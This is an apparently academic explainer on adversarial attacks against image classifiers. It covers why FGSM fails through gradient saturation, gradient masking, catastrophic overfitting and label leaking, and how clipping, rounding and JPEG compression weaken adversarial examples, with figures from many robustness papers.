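Saturation can make one network look more robust than another when it isn't. Under PGD with a limit on the overall length of the change, a network 16 times as wide as the smallest one appeared 10.14 points more accurate, but the difference fell to 0.41 points after the repairs. Pruning, which removes small weights from a trained network, seemed to lower a WideResNet's accuracy under attack by more than 25 points, but the drop was less than 1 point with the repaired attack. The repairs made little difference to an adversarially trained WideResNet, which kept 67.62% accuracy under plain FGSM and 66.46% under the repaired version.

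Reducing saturation does not bring FGSM close to PGD on every network. With weight decay, the CIFAR-10 WideResNet kept 31.47% accuracy under FGSM and 20.31% after both repairs. Without weight decay, it kept 21.90% and 5.94%. PGD reduced accuracy to 0.02% in both cases. So weight decay reduced saturation but apparently made another cause of failure worse, most likely curvature. Very strong weight decay also slowed PGD, which left 7.11% of images correctly classified after 5 steps but fewer than 0.1% after 100.

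Saturation might also explain why FGSM fooled Gomes's 100-epoch network less often than the 20-epoch one, and why Kurakin's iterative attack stalled when it moved away from the true class. Neither result proves that saturation was the cause.

### Attacking the logits directly

An attacker can avoid the exponentials by minimising the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the runner-up's. The margin's gradient is the difference between those two logits' gradients, with no probability factors that could round to zero. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the highest non-target logit minus the target's logit.

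In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner compared the logit difference with six other objectives on 1,000 MNIST cases. Their attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. It has no fixed budget, so its failures come from the search rather than from a limit on the size of the change. For each digit, they recorded the result for the hardest target class. With one method of keeping pixels in the valid range, three objectives built directly on the probabilities, such as 0.5 minus the target's probability, succeeded 17%, 18% and 24% of the time. With two other methods, they succeeded 35% to 59% of the time. The logit difference succeeded 100% of the time with all three methods.

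Cross-entropy for the target class also reached 100%, although with the first method its changes were 29% larger on average. It also uses a probability, but taking the logarithm keeps the gradient from vanishing when that probability is tiny. If the target's probability is e⁻²⁰, the derivative with respect to the target's logit is about 0.000000002 for the probability but about 1 for its logarithm. Cross-entropy therefore saturates only when the model is confident in the class whose loss the attacker is using, which is the true class in an untargeted attack on a correctly classified image.

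Lee and Chandrakasan ran the same kind of search on two small CIFAR-10 networks. The search always succeeded when it used the logit difference. When it used an objective based on cross-entropy, its success rate fell to 88.62% on the network trained without weight decay and 93.41% on the one trained with it. The loss was zero on the images where it failed.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was a defence that produced saturation on a grand scale, though its designers hoped it would smooth the network. It uses a softmax with a "temperature" T, which means dividing every logit by T before exponentiating. The defender

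1. trains a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100;
2. runs it on the training images, still at that temperature, and records its probabilities;
3. trains a second network of the same size on those probabilities, again at T = 100;
4. uses the second network with T = 1.

During training the second network has to produce logits about 100 times larger than usual to make up for the division. At step 4 the division stops but the large logits remain. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits and found an average total of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. In most cases, the distilled network's probabilities for the wrong classes were so small that both they and the gradient rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

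In the original tests, the defence cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%. On MNIST, success fell steadily as the temperature rose, from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. But Carlini and Wagner's logit-based attacks fooled the distilled networks every time. The average change these attacks needed had almost no correlation with the temperature (−0.05), so raising the temperature had made the older attacks fail without moving adversarial examples further from the original inputs.

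They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They made examples on an ordinary network and kept perturbing them until the wrong class led by a wide margin. Once that lead reached 40, all the examples transferred to the distilled network.

FGSM at first fails on distilled networks because the gradients are almost always zero. Dividing the logits by T should fix this, but FGSM is an exception. The defence still worked against it after the division, and Carlini and Wagner said they couldn't explain why. Curvature could be the reason, but they didn't test this.

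### Losses that adjust their own scale

Dividing by a fixed number only works if the attacker picks a suitable one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, proposed a loss that gives the same value whatever the scale of the logits:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

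DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". For the cat photograph it is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = −0.75, and it would still be −0.75 if every logit were 100 times larger. It is between −1 and 0 when the model is right and positive when the model is wrong. The plain logit difference grows with the logits, but FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so this matters only when the logits are large or small enough to cause new rounding problems.

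Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 defended models. With the best fixed-step version of PGD, the models' average accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy, 50.42% under the logit difference and 50.47% under DLR. The last two are about equal on average, but the logit difference was up to 21 points worse than DLR on some models and never more than 5 points better.

Yu and Xu kept cross-entropy but rescaled the logits separately for each image. At every step, their loss divides all the logits by the current gap between the top two, so the rescaled gap is always 1. The gradient calculation treats this divisor as a constant. Every class still contributes to the gradient, whereas the logit difference uses only two logits and DLR at most three. They argue that ignoring the other logits weakens an attack, and on some adversarially trained networks the logit difference and DLR did slightly worse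 than ordinary cross-entropy.

Their most relevant result for FGSM comes from a defended CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein had also used to demonstrate vanishing gradients. Gaps between its top two logits ran into the thousands. It classified 81.30% of clean images correctly and 79.83% after FGSM with ε = 0.031, so the attack had fooled it on about 2% of the images it originally got right. With the rescaled loss, one step lowered accuracy to 49.76%, a success rate of about 39%. PGD with 100 steps went from 79.79% to 40.06%. (The caption for these results names a different defence, TRADES, but the numbers match this network's results elsewhere in the paper.)

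Yu and Xu also blame rounding when cross-entropy does poorly on networks with small margins, but their evidence for this is weaker. On a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, margins stayed below 10, yet the rescaled loss still lowered accuracy under PGD from 55.21% to 53.22%. If rounding had caused this 2-point difference, switching ordinary PGD to 64-bit arithmetic should have removed most of it, because 64-bit rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller than 32-bit ones. But when they ran ordinary PGD in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, the network's accuracy hardly changed. Rescaling probably helps the attack here for another reason, such as changing how much weight each wrong class gets.

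Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the fixed gap of 1 with a value t that they recalculate at each step to make the useful part of the gradient as large as possible compared with the rounding error. With two classes and a correctly classified image, that part is proportional to

t / (1 + eᵗ),

which peaks at t ≈ 1.28, so the earlier choice of 1 was already close. The improvement was correspondingly small. On the 15 defended CIFAR-10 networks they tested at ε = 8/255, the new loss never lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 points compared with the old one.

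## How can training make FGSM fail without making the model robust?

Saturation weakens FGSM by making the gradient too small to compute accurately. Training can also produce gradients of ordinary size that point in useless directions. This happens most easily when developers train a network on FGSM's output, because the network can reduce its training loss either by becoming robust to perturbations or by making FGSM produce harmless ones. In the second case, the network scores well against FGSM even though PGD may still fool it on every image.

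### Gradients that don't help an attacker

The general name for this is gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses an earlier definition, in which a defence masks gradients if it "does not have useful gradients" for making adversarial examples. Adversarial examples still exist within the budget, but an attacker who follows the gradient has trouble finding them.

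A network can learn to mask its gradients during training, or its designer can build the masking in, on purpose or by accident. Athalye and colleagues call built-in masking "obfuscated gradients" and describe three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 grey levels before classifying the image. The derivative of rounding is zero everywhere except at the jumps between levels, so the gradient is zero and FGSM returns the original image. The network behind the rounding step may still be just as easy to fool. To attack such a defence, Athalye and colleagues keep the rounding when they compute the prediction but leave it out when they compute the gradient. This gradient is only approximate, but it is good enough for an attack that takes many steps. Numerical errors can also shatter gradients, as they did in defensive distillation.

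Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the network or the image at prediction time. A gradient computed for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many draws.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that run a network in a loop, feeding each output back in as the next input. Backpropagation through the loop multiplies many derivatives together. Over 100 passes, shrinking the gradient by 10% each time would leave about 0.003% of it, while enlarging it by 10% each time would make it nearly 14,000 times larger. FGSM ignores the gradient's size, so a uniform change would matter only once the entries became too small or too large for the computer to store. The attacker can avoid the problem by describing the image with different variables, chosen so that the loop leaves the image unchanged. The gradient can then be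 computed without going through the loop.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. Four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy when tested without the adversarial training that some of them add.

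### Two ways to lower the same loss

Masking that nobody designed is harder to recognise. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low on the worst image within the budget, which means minimising the average of

max L(x + δ, y), where no pixel of δ exceeds ε.

Finding the worst image takes many gradient steps for every training image, so developers often save time by using FGSM's single step instead. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a flexible enough network can then reach a low training loss in two very different ways. It can be robust, so that every image within the budget has a low loss, including the one FGSM produces. Or it can reach what they call a degenerate minimum, where

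L(x_FGSM, y) ≪ max L(x + δ, y).

Here, images with a high loss exist nearby, but FGSM doesn't find them.

Training can make FGSM fail without making the model robust because the same weights determine both how the network classifies a perturbed image and which perturbation FGSM produces. In the earlier overshooting example, for example, the full FGSM step leaves the margin unchanged, although half the step would fool the network.

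Tramèr and colleagues looked for this effect in an Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step examples aimed at the least likely class.

| Measurement | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after the one-step attack, relative to an iterative attack | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average length of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

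(They write that the one-step attack gets "within 19%" of the best loss, but they treat the fall to 7% as a deterioration, so the figures must be ratios.)

The gradient became longer, so the network hadn't simply become flat around the images, but the gradient's direction had become almost useless. If both attacks changed every pixel by the full budget, a cosine of 0.13 would mean that they moved 56.5% of the pixels the same way, and a cosine of 0.02 would mean 51%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

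For each of 500 correctly classified images, they also searched for up to 100 perturbations that fooled the network, partly followed the gradient and were at right angles to one another. On the adversarially trained network, with budgets of 10 or 16 on the 0–255 scale, the search found none for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the others. So following the gradient failed on most images, but on most of the rest it led to a large region of adversarial examples.

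### A random first step

Plots of the loss showed that it curved sharply very close to the image. An attacker can therefore move a short distance away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues' attack, R+FGSM, does this in two moves:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′, y))

The attack sets α to ε/2, so each pixel first moves by half the budget in a random direction and then by the other half in the direction of the gradient's sign. The pixel ends up ε from its original value if both moves are in the same direction, and back where it started if they are in opposite directions. About half the pixels therefore don't change, and on a linear model this attack would typically raise the loss much less than FGSM.

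The attack caused more errors than a single step from the original image on all five ImageNet networks tested. The table gives top-1 error rates in per cent for attacks aimed at the least likely class, with ε = 16/256.

| Network | One step | Random move, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2 | 70.5 | 78.5 |
| Inception v3 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Inception v3 (adv.) | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
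| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| Inception ResNet v2 (adv.) | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

The random move raised the success rate on the adversarially trained Inception v3 from about 6% to 55%, after subtracting clean errors. It also beat two gradient steps, so a random first move was more useful on this model than one that followed the gradient. On the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps did better.

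The random move also helped against undefended networks, by about 13 percentage points on ordinary Inception v3, so some improvement doesn't indicate that training has masked the gradient. But a gain of 49 points is much harder to explain without masking.

To make the degenerate minimum harder to reach, Tramèr and colleagues added training examples made on other networks with fixed weights, which the network in training can't weaken by changing its own gradients. On one Inception v3 trained this way, the one-step attack reached 18% of the iterative attack's loss, almost as much as on an ordinary network. The network's error rate under the white-box one-step attack was 43.3%, compared with 26.6% for the network trained only on its own examples, even though its error rate under the worst of the transferred attacks was lower, at 33.4% compared with 40.8%. White-box attacks with a random first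 move or many steps still fooled both networks about equally often.

### When the perturbation gives away the label

Training on FGSM examples can even make a network more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. When Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 this way, it correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 86.2% to 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on the budget. At 88.7%, the formula (c − a)/c gives a success rate of about −16%.

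Kurakin and colleagues call this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the loss, so the perturbation carries information about that label. With logistic regression, for example, FGSM adds one fixed pattern to every image of one class and the negative of that pattern to every image of the other. A network that learned to recognise the two patterns could get the label right while ignoring the picture. FGSM perturbations for deep networks vary more from image to image, but Kurakin and colleagues believe they are still simple and predictable enough for a network to learn.

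Label leaking disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label. A network trained and tested on one-step examples aimed at the least likely class was 77.3% accurate on clean examples and 72.0% to 73.4% accurate under attack. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are less predictable.

Preventing label leaking doesn't make training on one-step attacks effective against stronger attacks. A network trained on the one-step least-likely-class attack kept 73.9% accuracy under that attack at ε = 16. Under the iterative version, it kept only 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network.

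Kurakin and colleagues recommend testing robustness with the model's predicted label instead of the true one. This stops FGSM from helping the model on images it originally got wrong. But for images the model originally got right, the two labels are the same, so FGSM produces the same perturbation. The change therefore doesn't affect a success rate that counts only those images.

Label leaking can also be too small to notice. On MNIST, the adversarially trained classifier from the 2014 FGSM paper leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000 test images, far fewer than the errors the attack caused.

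### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on FGSM examples can make a network robust for many epochs before its robustness suddenly collapses. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. The network continues to resist FGSM, but its accuracy under PGD drops to around zero, even on training images, unlike in robust overfitting.

Wong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several versions of FGSM and a maximum perturbation of 8/255. They tested each network with 50 steps of PGD from 10 random starts.

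| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| FGSM from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

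Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the two networks with no robustness score about as well on it as the best of the others.

The kind of random start matters too. Wong and colleagues chose each pixel's starting change uniformly between −ε and ε, while R+FGSM starts by moving every pixel up or down by the same amount, α. When Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM examples, it reached over 90% accuracy under R+FGSM but only 18.0% under PGD.

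Wong and colleagues suggest that training examples need to cover the whole range of allowed changes. Plain FGSM and R+FGSM mostly change each pixel by either 0 or ε, so the network rarely trains on anything in between. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained robust networks on PGD examples that changed every pixel by the full ε.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead tried to keep the gradient reliable. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point have different directions. The penalty prevented catastrophic overfitting, even at larger budgets, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

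*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) tracks masking in a WideResNet-28 during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts after 4,000 training updates, but PGD raised it much more than FGSM after 60,000. One of the paper's remedies penalises differences between the network's logits for an FGSM example and its logits for an iterative example made from the same image.

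Many other remedies have followed. Teymourian and colleagues group them into methods that add randomness, methods that adapt the step size and methods that add a penalty to the loss.

### How the weights reach the degenerate minimum

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 and saved its weights every 100 batches. With three random seeds, robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. Over 100 batches, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

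Pan also kept a running average of the weights from recent training. A network using these averaged weights had 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. At checkpoints saved after the collapse, Pan moved in small steps from the averaged weights to the current ones. The network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness, but the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%. In these runs, no barrier in the training loss separates the robust solution from the degenerate one, and training does little to push the weights back.

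The cosine between the attack directions gave a brief warning, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD dropped. Measurements taken once per epoch missed this fall. After the collapse, even a short PGD attack made the model look more robust than it was, with accuracy rising to 86% under three steps of 2/255.

Images lost their robustness at different times during the collapse. About 16% of the originally robust images lost it at least 100 batches before the median image, and images with small margins tended to lose it first. The order was similar in a separately trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

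Pan's remedy is to replace the weights with their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on a validation set falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan combined this with a training method that penalises differences between the logits for clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the resets and none of four collapsed with them. The networks trained with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.49% for multi-step PGD training with weight averaging, which took about twice as much computation. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse cannot rule out a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

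The remedy doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift too. This also limits Pan's theoretical explanation, which assumes that the drift has no consistent direction. Pan says this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, but most of the detailed measurements come from that kind of training. They are good evidence of what happens during a collapse, but weaker evidence of why the weights start to drift.

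Other recent explanations concern what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that when catastrophic overfitting occurred, a network almost completely lost the features that several classes share. It compared networks before and after the collapse, so this loss could be a cause or a consequence. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden, learned response to a particular trigger pattern. On this view, the network overfits to the FGSM perturbation as if it were a trigger, much as it does in label leaking.

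### Masking without FGSM training

Training on a multi-step attack doesn't always prevent masking. TRADES, for example, penalises the network when its predictions for a clean image and a perturbed one differ. It uses several gradient steps to find a perturbation that makes this difference large. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained CIFAR-100 networks that differed only in their random seeds, and got two kinds of result. Square Attack, in the table below, is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a black-box method that uses no gradients.

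| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

Someone choosing between these networks by their PGD results would pick the unstable one, which is only about half as accurate under AutoAttack.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. With the settings above, 7 of 10 runs were unstable. Halving the batch size to 128 made all 10 unstable, and doubling it to 512 left none unstable. Giving the robustness penalty more weight also made training more stable. Li and colleagues think the networks overfit to the perturbations that TRADES uses in training. In some epochs, a network was even more accurate on perturbed training images than on clean ones, as in label leaking, although the TRADES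 attack doesn't use the true label. Some runs recovered without intervention, which led them to propose adding random noise to the training images whenever a measure of masking gets too high.

A model can also mask its gradients without adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies models that classify an image by its similarity to the training images, as measured by a function called a kernel. Comparing each new image with every training image is slow, so some versions approximate the kernel with many random waves. For the Laplace kernel, a few of these waves have extremely high frequencies.

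Such a wave can dominate the gradient while hardly affecting the prediction. For example, 0.01 · sin(1000t) changes a score by at most 0.01, but its slope can be as large as 10. An attack that follows the gradient then mostly follows these tiny waves. In tests by Yadav and colleagues, the black-box attack SPSA reduced these models' accuracy much more than white-box attacks did. They found no such problem with the Gaussian kernel, or with the Laplace kernel without the random approximation.

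### When a low success rate is real

A low FGSM success rate alone isn't evidence of masking, because FGSM should also fail when the model is robust. Wong and colleagues trained a small MNIST network on FGSM examples from random starts, then used an exact verification method to prove that, for 96.8% of the test images, no change within ε = 0.1 could fool it. Its clean accuracy was 99.2%, so no attack with that budget can have a success rate above about 2.4%. Verification took too long at ε = 0.3, and for larger networks in general.

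For larger networks, the evidence comes from failed attacks. Athalye and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group had trained on PGD examples, and it kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031. They concluded that this kind of training doesn't cause obfuscated gradients. In Vivek and Babu's experiments, FGSM and PGD also raised the loss by similar amounts throughout PGD training.

A masked network can look better than a robust one when FGSM is the only attack tested. This happened with a network Gomes tested, which kept 73.0% accuracy under FGSM but 0.0% under PGD.

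Kernel machines may be another case of real robustness. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, Yadav and colleagues found that a model with a Gaussian kernel kept 73.4% accuracy at ε = 40/255 without adversarial training. An adversarially trained convolutional network kept 28.0%, although it may have been trained on much smaller perturbations. They found no sign of masking in black-box tests of the kernel model, but they acknowledge that their main attacks were designed for neural networks and could make the kernel model look more robust than it is.

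## How do clipping, rounding and model settings weaken a finished example?

Later steps can make an attack fail even when its gradient is good. Clipping cancels any change that would make a pure black pixel darker or a pure white pixel brighter. Saving the image rounds its pixel values, and JPEG compression alters them much more. The test may also run on a slightly different model from the one the attacker used. Rounding has little effect on FGSM at the usual perturbation sizes, because FGSM changes each pixel by several levels, but clipping can weaken the attack a lot on images with many pure black or white pixels.

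### Pixels with no room to move

On the 0–1 scale, a black pixel has the value 0. If FGSM darkens it by ε = 0.25, the result is −0.25, which clipping sets back to 0, leaving the pixel unchanged.

Suppose a two-class linear model for 28 × 28 images has 784 weights, all of size 0.01, and 80% of an image's pixels are black. Without clipping, FGSM with ε = 0.25 lowers the margin by

0.25 × 784 × 0.01 = 1.96.

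Now suppose the attack needs to darken half of the black pixels, which is 40% of the image. Clipping cancels all of those changes. If every other pixel has room for the full step, the margin falls by

0.60 × 1.96 ≈ 1.18.

An image with a margin of 1.5 is therefore still classified correctly, although the unclipped step would have lowered its margin to −0.46. Clipping can weaken the attack more on MNIST, because most of the other pixels are ink and can't get much brighter. If they were all pure white and the attack needed to brighten half of them, the margin would fall by only 0.98.

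A better attack couldn't recover this loss. Under an L∞ budget each pixel has its own allowance, so other pixels can't use what a black pixel leaves unused. In a two-class linear model, clipped FGSM sets every pixel to the most damaging valid value within its allowance, so it is still the best possible attack. To fool the model on this image, an attacker would need an ε of about 0.32 instead of 0.19, assuming the unblocked pixels had room for the larger change.

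Code that skips clipping will often report a higher success rate, but some of its successes will have pixel values outside the range an ordinary image file can store. The difference should be smaller for most photographs than for MNIST. At ε = 8/255, clipping affects only pixels less than 8 levels from black or white on the 0–255 scale.

The valid range also depends on the network's preprocessing. Petrov and Hospedales attacked VGG networks, whose preprocessing subtracts a different constant from each colour channel. Blue values then run from about −104 to 151 and red values from about −124 to 131. Their attack software allowed only one minimum and one maximum for all channels, so they reversed the preprocessing before clipping to 0–255.

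Their Inception networks use a range of −1 to 1, which is twice as wide as 0 to 1. Applying ε = 0.2 to these rescaled values therefore changes the pixels by only 0.1 on the 0–1 scale. This mistake can weaken the attack considerably, since halving ε sharply reduced FGSM's success rate on Inkawhich's digit classifier.

Gradient clipping is a different technique that limits the size of the weight gradients during training, so that one batch of images can't change the weights too much. It can affect how the trained network responds to attacks, as it may have done for the network Gomes trained this way, but it doesn't change the pixels of a finished example. Clipping the input gradient during an FGSM attack wouldn't change the example either, because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, and shrinking the entries leaves their signs the same.

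### Budgets that pixels share

Some attacks limit the total change instead of the change to each pixel. An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, and an L2 budget limits the square root of the sum of their squares. Under either budget, changing one pixel leaves less for the others. If clipping then cancels part of a change, the attack has wasted budget it could have used on other pixels.

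Take an image with two pixels, 0.9 and 0.5, and an attack that brightens both equally with an L2 budget of 0.5. Without clipping, each pixel would rise by 0.354. But the first pixel reaches 1 after rising by 0.1, so the actual change has length √(0.1² + 0.354²) = 0.367, and about a quarter of the budget goes unused. The remedy is to scale up the perturbation until its length after clipping is 0.5. Here the second pixel must rise by η, where

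0.1² + η² = 0.5²,

which gives η = 0.49.

With many pixels, scaling up causes more clipping, which requires more scaling. Earlier code found the right scale, η, by repeated trials. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) showed how to calculate it exactly. Each pixel's contribution to the squared length grows in proportion to η² until the pixel reaches its limit, then stays constant, so a plot of the total against η² is made of straight segments. The algorithm sorts the points at which pixels reach their limits, then finds the segment where the total equals ε², the square of the target length.

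The same method works for L1 and other Lp norms with finite p, but it is unnecessary for L∞. In an L∞ attack such as FGSM, every unclipped pixel already moves by the full ε, so scaling up the perturbation would exceed the budget.

Clipping can waste even more of an L1 budget. If the loss is linear and pixels have no limits, the best L1 attack puts the whole budget into the pixel value with the largest gradient entry. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses a budget of 12 for CIFAR-10, whose pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so clipping that step would discard at least eleven-twelfths of it. The best valid step moves pixel values to their limits one at a time, starting with the largest gradient entry, until the budget runs out. For random images, Croce and Hein calculate that this changes more than 24 values on average, as expected if a typical value can move by about 0.5.

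This problem recurs after every step of a multi-step attack. Older L1 attacks first brought the perturbation back within the L1 budget and then clipped the pixels to the valid range. Croce and Hein prove that this never leaves a larger perturbation than projecting onto both limits at once, and often leaves a smaller one. Projecting onto both at once takes about the same computing time, and it made the attacks stronger in almost all of their comparisons. For L∞ the two methods give the same result, because both limits apply to each pixel separately.

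Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured how much less effective an attack can become when a limit is applied only at the end. They attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with an L1 budget of 4 and a second limit of 16/255 on the change to any pixel value. They used 4,750 correctly classified images to test APGD, an adaptive version of PGD, and FMN, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model.

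| Attack | Success when clipping the finished example | Success when enforcing the limit at every step |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| FMN | 3.8% | 91.9% |

Without the second limit, both attacks succeeded about 96% of the time. Late clipping probably hurt FMN more because its examples lie only just past the decision boundary. A limit of 16/255 is much stricter than the valid pixel range, so clipping to that range should reduce success far less.

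*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compares three ways to keep pixels valid during a long search. The simplest is to clip after every step, but this can interfere with optimisers that carry part of one step over into the next. Another is to let the values leave the valid range and compute the loss on a clipped copy. A pixel that has gone well past 1 then has a gradient of zero, so the search may never bring it back. The third writes each pixel as

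(tanh(w) + 1) / 2,

which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over w instead.

When the objective was the logit difference, the average L2 change on MNIST was 3.41 with clipping after every step, 4.11 with clipping inside the loss and 3.47 with the change of variables. Clipping doesn't affect FGSM's gradient, because FGSM computes it only once, at the original image, before any clipping.

### Rounding to whole numbers

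If the original image came from a file with whole-number pixel values and ε is 8/255, FGSM moves each value by exactly 8 levels or stops at 0 or 255. The results are whole numbers, so rounding them when saving the image loses nothing. Software that drops the decimals instead of rounding can still cause small errors, for example by turning 207.99999 into 207. Resizing an image before the attack tends to produce fractional values, which change when the image is saved.

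Rounding can erase very small perturbations. Cubuk and colleagues caused errors on ImageNet by changing pixel values by at most 0.2 on the 0–255 scale. If the original values were whole numbers, rounding would restore every pixel and undo those errors.

For larger perturbations, whether an example still fools the model after rounding depends on how far past the decision boundary it lies. Rounding to the nearest whole number changes a pixel by at most half a level, or 1/510 on the 0–1 scale. In the linear model with 784 weights of size 0.01, this changes the margin by at most 7.84/510, or about 0.015. An example with a margin of −0.46 will still fool the model, but one with a margin of −0.01 might not.

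Carlini and Wagner report that rounding rarely affects FGSM's success rate at ε = 0.1. Their own attacks make much smaller changes, so they rounded every image before counting successes. When rounding spoiled an example, they could always repair it by changing one pixel value at a time.

*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) tested attacks on small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on Inception v3 for ImageNet. The table shows success rates before and after rounding, on images the models had originally classified correctly. The Carlini–Wagner row is for a single 100-step search.

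| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99% → 99% | 97% → 95% | 85% → 88% |
| Basic iterative method, 20 steps | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% → 98% | 97% → 87% | 100% → 97% |

The first two attacks were run with several budgets on each image and counted as successful if any budget worked. This partly hides the effect of rounding. On ImageNet, the average L2 length of FGSM's smallest successful change was 3.02 without rounding and 9.18 with it, so the rounded attack needed much larger changes to reach a similar success rate.

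An attack can also account for rounding while it runs. Zhang and colleagues designed a 20-step attack that succeeded on every ImageNet image they tested. When they rounded only at the end, the average change to an image had a length of 1.44. Rounding after every step reduced this to 0.41, because later steps could correct the rounding errors.

The rounding method also affects how often the finished examples fool the model. *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on images from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For Carlini–Wagner examples on an ImageNet Inception v3, the success rate was 24.6% after rounding to the nearest whole number, 82.0% after dropping the decimals and 81.4% after always rounding up.

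Dropping the decimals probably did better because it makes some of the changes larger. If an attack changes a pixel from 100 to 99.8, rounding to the nearest whole number restores 100, but dropping the decimals gives 99, which is five times the intended change. Always rounding up does the same for pixels that the attack brightens. Zhu and colleagues also tried rounding each value up or down according to the sign of the gradient, which raised the success rate to 96.3%. PGD examples, which had a large budget of 0.3, fooled every network at least 95% of the time regardless of the rounding method.

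### JPEG compression

JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, and lower quality settings discard more of it. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) applies JPEG compression at quality 75 to FGSM examples made for OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier with 58% clean accuracy. The success rates below come from subtracting the clean errors, as in earlier sections.

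| ε (0–255 scale) | Accuracy after FGSM | Accuracy after FGSM and JPEG | Success rate before JPEG | Success rate after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 60% | 17% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 81% | 55% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 71% |

At ε = 1, JPEG compression undid most of the successful attacks. In one case, the network classified a clean picture as an agama, a kind of lizard, with 99% confidence. FGSM changed the label to "rock crab" with 93% confidence, and compression restored "agama" at 96%. At ε = 10, most of the errors remained after compression. Some of them may come from JPEG itself, because compression also lowered the network's confidence on clean images.

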